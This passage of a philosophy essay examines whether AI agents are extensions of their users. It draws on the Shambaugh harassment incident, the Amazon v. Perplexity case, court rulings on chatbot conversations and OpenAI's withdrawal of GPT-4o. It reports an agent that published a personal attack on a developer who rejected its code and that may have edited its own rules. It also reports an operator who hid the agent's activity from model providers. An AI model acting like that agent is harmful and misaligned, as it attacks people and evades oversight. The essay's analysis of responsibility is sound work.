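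The agent responded by publishing an attack of about 1,100 words on Shambaugh. Willison (2026), a programmer, notes that the agent replied to the rejection with a link to the post. According to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*, the agent had searched through Shambaugh's earlier contributions and accused him of hypocrisy and selfishness. It later published an apology, but the attack stayed online. Shambaugh says that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side.

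The operator came forward anonymously later that month and called the project a social experiment. He had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. When it reported a comment, he usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". He says he neither ordered the attack nor read it before it went up. After the agent told him about the angry reactions, he replied only that it should act more professionally, and he left it running for six days after the attack.

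No one has independently confirmed this account. Shambaugh found that the agent had been active day and night for 59 hours and had published the attack eight hours in, which suggests that no one was typing for it. But the operator could have sent it instructions during that time, and the available logs cover only its public activity. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that it acted without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a person was pretending to be an AI. These are the victim's own estimates, but he lays out the evidence on each side in detail.

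If the operator directed the attack, he is plainly to blame for it. If his account is true, he didn't know about the attack in advance, but that was because he had told the agent not to ask him. He could have reviewed its posts or stopped it from blogging about named people. He may not have foreseen a personal attack, but an agent that argued with strangers and published without review was likely to upset someone, so he was careless, though not malicious. After the agent reported the reaction, he could no longer say he didn't know, so any gap in responsibility before publication doesn't extend to the six days that followed.

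The agent's personality file is the best evidence for a gap of the kind Matthias described. It included lines such as "Don't stand down" and an instruction to have strong opinions, but no instruction to attack anyone. OpenClaw's default version of the file invites the agent to edit it, and the operator says he doesn't know when the line about not standing down appeared. If the agent added that line, it changed its own rules while in use, as the robot dog did. Even then, the operator had chosen to run an agent that could rewrite its own rules, and had chosen not to watch how they changed.

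The makers of OpenClaw wrote the default file and other companies supplied the models, so he wasn't the only person involved. But he is a poor example of a moral crumple zone, because he had a lot of control and chose not to use it. According to a comment from the agent's account, an operator is less responsible than a boss, since a boss can retrain or dismiss an employee, while an operator can only add a note to the instructions. This is wrong, because he could have switched the agent off at any time. He also rotated it between models from different companies so that no single company could see everything it was doing, which made it harder for any of them to notice a problem.

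The file did contain a safeguard, described there as the only real rule. The agent was not to be "an asshole" or leak private information, and everything else was "fair game". This resembles the general reminder about fairness that did little to stop the newer models from cheating in the die-roll task. A specific ban on writing about named people might have worked better. However, the experiments tested whether models would obey dishonest instructions, and this agent may not have received any.

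The incident does not support the hypothesis that harm can pass for competence. The agent was not modelled on its operator, and he missed the attack because he wasn't reading what it wrote, not because it felt like his own work. The incident is also a weak test of extension. The agent was hardly a candidate for being part of him by the standards of Otto's notebook, since it had its own name and accounts and he exchanged only a few words with it at a time.

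Still, he disowned the attack in the strong sense, writing that he didn't know why MJ Rathbun had "decided" to post it. Yet The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes him telling the agent, "we had good intentions, but things just didn't work out". He treated the intentions as shared but the attack as the agent's alone. If his account is true, he may be right that he didn't attack Shambaugh. But he is responsible for letting the agent act on its own and telling it not to consult him, whether or not it was ever part of him.

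## The shopping agent in court: whether law treats an AI agent as its user

An American appeals court has had to decide who is acting when an AI agent uses a website. The case concerns Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Comet runs on the user's computer, as Chrome does, and includes an optional agent called the Assistant. If Joan is logged in to Amazon and asks the Assistant for coffee filters, it takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions on where to go next.

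Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in its shop. In a letter demanding that Perplexity stop, Amazon (2025) accused it of disguising Comet as Google Chrome. Amazon also said it had blocked Comet in August 2025, and that Perplexity had released a new version within 24 hours to get round the block. Perplexity disputes that it did this knowingly. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

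### Two descriptions of one visit

Perplexity argued that Joan is entitled to use her own Amazon account and that the Assistant is software she uses to do so. It compared the Assistant to Apple's browser, Safari, which can fill in a customer's address and card number at the checkout, though nobody would think Apple was the customer. Perplexity said that any intentions the Assistant has are the user's, because it has none "apart from what the user directs it to do".

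Amazon replied that Perplexity's servers direct the Assistant, so the Assistant's actions are Perplexity's. It argued that Safari passively displays pages, whereas the Assistant, by Perplexity's own account, "behaves like an efficient human shopper". Amazon also wanted the Assistant to identify itself. Browsers send websites a line of text identifying the software, and Amazon could have blocked the Assistant if that line had disclosed that an agent was active.

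Both companies have money at stake. Perplexity has a product to sell, and it says in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* that Amazon objects because agents "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising.

Perplexity's claim about intentions is too strong. A delegate can do what Joan asked and still choose her coffee by a formula that leaves out something she cares about, so its choices don't all come from her directions. But Amazon's conclusion doesn't follow from that. Even if Perplexity's model picked the coffee filters, Joan was the one who wanted filters and sent it to look for them.

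### The rulings

On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon customers' password-protected accounts while the case continued. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), she thought the access was probably unlawful because Amazon had not authorised it, whether or not its customers had.

She had a precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which a company used Facebook members' accounts with their permission and carried on after Facebook told it to stop. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that this was unauthorised access. The judges compared the company to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and turns up at the bank with a shotgun.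 The bank can bar him even though his friend has given him permission to open the box.

On this reasoning, an agent can act for Joan and still have no right to enter. The order, as quoted in PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back*, covered software that acts "on behalf of, or at the instruction of, any user". So Chesney didn't deny that the Assistant works for its user, but she thought it needed the shop's permission too.

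The Ninth Circuit put her order on hold during the appeal and cancelled it on August 4. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Smith (2026) wrote for the three judges that Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity had accessed its computers. The hacking law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and "whoever" means a person or a company. The Assistant is "a tool, not a person", so only Perplexity or the user could have accessed the computers under that law.

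The Supreme Court has said that accessing a computer means entering it, and Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's, only the user's browser. Amazon's own expert had conceded this, according to PPC Land's *Why Amazon's $69 billion ad business hangs on a browser lawsuit*. The judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon "with the help of the Assistant". They added that courts should read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour, and that on Amazon's reading, customers might be guilty of helping Perplexity hack.

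In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the legal commentator Kieran McCarthy (2026) read the decision as agreeing with his view that Chesney had made "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the law to agents. That is harsh, because she had called the case close and the Ninth Circuit itself accepted that no earlier decision fitted it well. In *Power Ventures*, the judges had assumed that the company accessed Facebook and considered only whether it had permission.

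In the August ruling, the judges found that Perplexity probably hadn't entered Amazon's computers, so they never decided whether a customer's permission would have been enough to let it in. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that an agent has whatever access its user has. Smith also left open whether evidence of greater control over the Assistant would change the answer, and whether Perplexity might be liable for the Assistant's actions under other laws.

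Amazon asked the court to reconsider. A software trade association supported the request, complaining that the ruling left it very unclear when a company is responsible for what its agent does, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The court denied the request on September 10, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

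Perplexity asked the trial court to dismiss the new complaint. At a hearing on November 20, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's own employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). On December 1, Eslinger (2026) reported in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* that the judge had dismissed part of the complaint but let the claims about iPhones and iPads proceed. As of December 2026, no court has finally decided whether Perplexity broke the law, and Amazon has no order keeping the Assistant out.

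### A tool is not yet a part

The August ruling treats what the Assistant does on Amazon as Joan's visit, so someone who thinks her delegate is part of her might welcome it. But the judges described the Assistant as a tool that helps her, as the embedded view would. An act can be Joan's even if the tool she uses is not part of her, as when she opens a tin with a tin opener.

The ruling also depends on where the agent runs, which is irrelevant under the parity principle. The judges asked which computer contacted Amazon's, and for Comet it was the user's own. Muse, however, runs on a computer that Meta operates. If Joan sent both agents to buy the same coffee filters, with the same instruction and permission, a court could find that she had entered Amazon's computers through Comet but that Meta had entered them through Muse. That distinction might be sensible in a law about breaking into computers,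 but it would be an absurd way to decide what is part of Joan, because her relation to both agents could be the same.

Counting the visit as Joan's can also work against her. The Ninth Circuit noted that Amazon can still regulate access through the terms its customers accept. When Amazon blocked Muse in September, its customers saw a notice that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" broke conditions they had agreed to. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, observes that the block and the amended complaint both rely on contract law, not hacking law. If Joan is the visitor, she is also the one who breaks the shop's rules, much as Resy held the venture capitalist responsible for what his software did.

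In its statement about Muse, Amazon instead treats the agent as a business in its own right, comparing it to a food delivery app that has to respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Amazon said that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, while Meta had said at the launch that Muse can't see passwords. The delivery comparison has some force because Meta has its own reasons for wanting Muse in the shop. But a delivery company normally chooses which restaurants to list, whereas Joan may have asked Muse for a particular product on Amazon. A shop can reasonably treat the same purchase as both its customer's order and another company's traffic.

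Another lawsuit shows why it can be too simple to call an agent the user's tool. Two Comet users have accused Perplexity of collecting the addresses of websites they visited after they had switched that collection off, according to CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature*. No court has ruled on the accusation. If it is true, the browser was collecting data for Perplexity while carrying out the users' instructions on the page.

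### Talking to a chatbot before a trial

In February 2026, two American judges faced the related question of whether someone who prepares for a court case with a chatbot can keep the conversation from the other side.

Bradley Heppner, a financial executive charged with fraud, used Anthropic's Claude to write reports on how he might defend himself, and later gave them to his lawyers. Federal agents seized the reports when they searched his home. In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff in New York held that they were not protected. Attorney-client privilege didn't apply because Claude is not a lawyer, and because Heppner couldn't reasonably expect confidentiality when Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to keep what users typed and share it with others, including the authorities. His lawyers also hadn't told him to use Claude. If they had, Rakoff thought, Claude might arguably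 have counted as something like an expert working for them.

A second protection, called work product, covers material prepared for a lawsuit. Rakoff held that it didn't apply either, because Heppner had written the reports on his own initiative and they didn't reflect his lawyers' strategy at the time.

In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, Sohyon Warner was suing without a lawyer in a federal court in Michigan, and the defendants demanded records of her use of AI tools in the case. Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti denied the demand because he considered the material her own preparation, which is protected as work product. A litigant gives up that protection only by showing the material to her opponent or by disclosing it in a way that makes it likely to reach the opponent. Patti found that Warner did neither by using ChatGPT, since such programs are "tools, not persons", even if they have administrators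 in the background.

The two judges seem to draw the boundary of the person in different places mostly because they were applying different rules. Rakoff treated typing a thought into Claude as telling it to a company, while Patti treated typing one into ChatGPT as more like making notes. A client can lose attorney-client privilege by telling almost any outsider what she and her lawyer said, but work product stays protected unless an opponent is likely to see it. A single conversation could therefore lose the privilege and keep work-product protection, even though the boundary of the person's mind is the same under both rules.

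The judges did differ over whose preparation counts, but the cases before them also differed. Warner was acting as her own lawyer, so the only legal strategy on her side was her own, while Heppner's lawyers were forming theirs without Claude. The federal rules for civil cases also expressly protect what a party prepares herself, and Heppner's case was criminal.

Neither result is evidence about extension. Those civil rules also protect documents that a litigant's consultant prepares for her, even though the consultant is a separate person, so Warner's conversation could be protected whether or not ChatGPT was part of her. Losing protection wouldn't show that ChatGPT was separate from its user either, since police with a warrant can take a suspect's blood and use it against him even though the blood was part of him.

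American law already distinguishes Otto's notebook from Inga's memory, a distinction Clark and Chalmers would find arbitrary. The state can't force Inga to testify against herself about what she remembers, but if Otto were a suspect, the police could generally seize his notebook with a warrant and read it. A defender of the extended mind may be right that the law is wrong about this and should change, but needs an argument that doesn't come from the law. Judges have reasons to draw the line at the skin that have little to do with what minds are made of, including the long history of forced confessions and investigators' need to read documents.

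### Damage as assault

If the law did recognise extended minds, the biggest change might be in how it treats damage to them. J. Adam Carter and Orestis Palermos developed Clark and Chalmers's remark about the moral significance of interfering with someone's surroundings into an argument in *Is Having Your Computer Compromised a Personal Assault?* (2016). In outline, it runs:

1. Intentionally harming a part of a person that is responsible for her mental faculties is a personal assault.
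2. A device outside the body can be such a part if it is integrated closely enough into her thinking.
3. So intentionally harming a device of that kind is a personal assault.

The first premise is plausible. If someone slipped Inga a drug that erased every address she knew and did nothing else to her, we would call it an attack on her. If a vandal burns Otto's notebook, Otto loses his addresses too. On this argument, the vandal has attacked Otto, not just destroyed a few dollars' worth of paper.

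The second premise is open to every dispute about whether minds extend. It also depends on the notebook being part of Otto himself, not just part of a system that does his remembering, and Wilson and Miyazono reject that step. Someone who rejects the conclusion can therefore treat it as another reason to doubt that the notebook is part of Otto.

Another objection, that the harm seems too easy to undo, is not strong, because a slap does no lasting damage and is still an assault. If Otto keeps a photocopy in a drawer, he loses an afternoon to the vandal, while the drug may have damaged Inga for good. But the photocopy affects how bad the attack was, not whether it was an attack on Otto.

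A more serious objection is that, as with the driver's stolen glasses, we can explain the wrong without supposing that the notebook was part of Otto. Stealing a wheelchair is worse than stealing a bicycle of the same price, because the wheelchair's owner may be unable to leave the house without it. A thief who knows this and steals it anyway does something cruel, whether or not the wheelchair is part of its owner's body. A legislature could likewise punish the destruction of memory aids more severely because of the harm to people like Otto. So Clark and Chalmers may be right about the moral significance of such acts even if, as Harris holds, no self extends.

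Intention matters as well. A person who spills coffee on the notebook by accident has not assaulted anyone. Most people who lose a digital aid lose it because a company is cutting costs or launching something newer. The company usually isn't trying to harm them, though it may know that some will be hurt.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning, then restored it for paying users within days because so many people complained. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. Bye and Kuhlmann (2026), in *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, cite an estimate that this affected 800,000 users.

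Bye and Kuhlmann object to how institutions treated the protests. The users said they knew what they had been talking to and had lost something that mattered to them, but others took their distress as a symptom of unhealthy dependence. Bye and Kuhlmann argue that nobody had earned the authority to override people's accounts of their own experience, although they accept that emotional attachment to chatbots can do harm, especially when companies design them to encourage it.

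They are right that a person's report of what she has lost deserves consideration. It is good evidence of how much the model mattered to her, but much weaker evidence that it was part of her. Many of the protesters said they had lost a friend. If so, the model was more like Nell Wooden than like her husband's memory, since a friend is a separate person. Others complained that the new model no longer suited the way they wrote or worked, and their loss is closer to Otto's. But a pianist may be just as lost for a while without her own piano, and that alone doesn't make the piano part of her.

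It also matters that OpenAI took away the model but left people their old conversations, which they could continue with a newer model. In Otto's terms, they still had the notebook but had lost the thing that read it and replied. The conversations are the better candidate for an extended memory, because they at least contain things the user had said and meant. People missed the model's way of responding, which they had come to like but had never consciously endorsed in advance.

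Suppose, though, that GPT-4o really was part of one user's mind. Whether OpenAI assaulted her by removing it would then depend on whether she had consented, as it would with surgery. She had accepted terms that let the company change or end the service, but probably with one tap, before the model meant anything to her. A surgeon would need much better consent than that to remove part of someone's memory. So anyone who thinks that these products become parts of people should also think that standard terms of service can't authorise their removal.

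A less drastic conclusion is that providers should give long notice, let people take their records with them, and keep an old model available where they can. People who hold the embedded view can support all of this, for the same reason that a town should warn residents before it closes the only bus route to the hospital. They can also say when a provider may stop offering a model. If the model were part of its users, it is hard to see how OpenAI could ever retire it while one of them objected, even if it was harming others.

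### Rewritten overnight

The first condition on Otto's notebook was that it be a constant in his life. This could mean that it is always there when he needs it, or that it stays the same. Clark and Chalmers mostly meant the first, and Joan's delegate satisfies it as long as the service is running. It may not satisfy the second. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT without changing its name, and the new version was so flattering that the company reversed the update within days.

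Change alone doesn't stop something from being part of a person. Inga's brain alters her memories while she sleeps, and a fever or a new medicine can make her short-tempered by morning, but we still consider the brain hers.

It matters more that somebody else makes the change. Suppose a careful stranger edits Otto's notebook every night. He corrects a few addresses, removes some he thinks Otto won't need and adds a restaurant he likes. Otto still carries the notebook all day, finds entries easily and believes what he reads, so it meets the first three conditions as well as before. It no longer meets the fourth, because Otto never endorsed the restaurant. The stranger has damaged the link between what the notebook contains and what Otto once accepted. Constancy, in the sense of being always at hand, doesn't protect that link.

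If the stranger were unlikely to edit the notebook, one could answer, as Clark and Chalmers did about the thief, that his power to edit it shouldn't count against it until he uses it. But providers routinely update their models, and Joan usually can't tell in advance which of the delegate's habits an update will change. A year of sensible grocery purchases gives her good reason to trust the version that made them, but rather less reason to trust the version that replaces it.

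The parts of a product can also differ in how constant they are. If Joan wrote her delegate's memory file herself and nobody else can alter it, the file is about as constant as Otto's notebook, even when the model that reads it changes. She could also run a freely downloadable model on her own computer, so no company could replace it while she slept. That would remove the stranger from the story, but she still wouldn't have endorsed this week's coffee.
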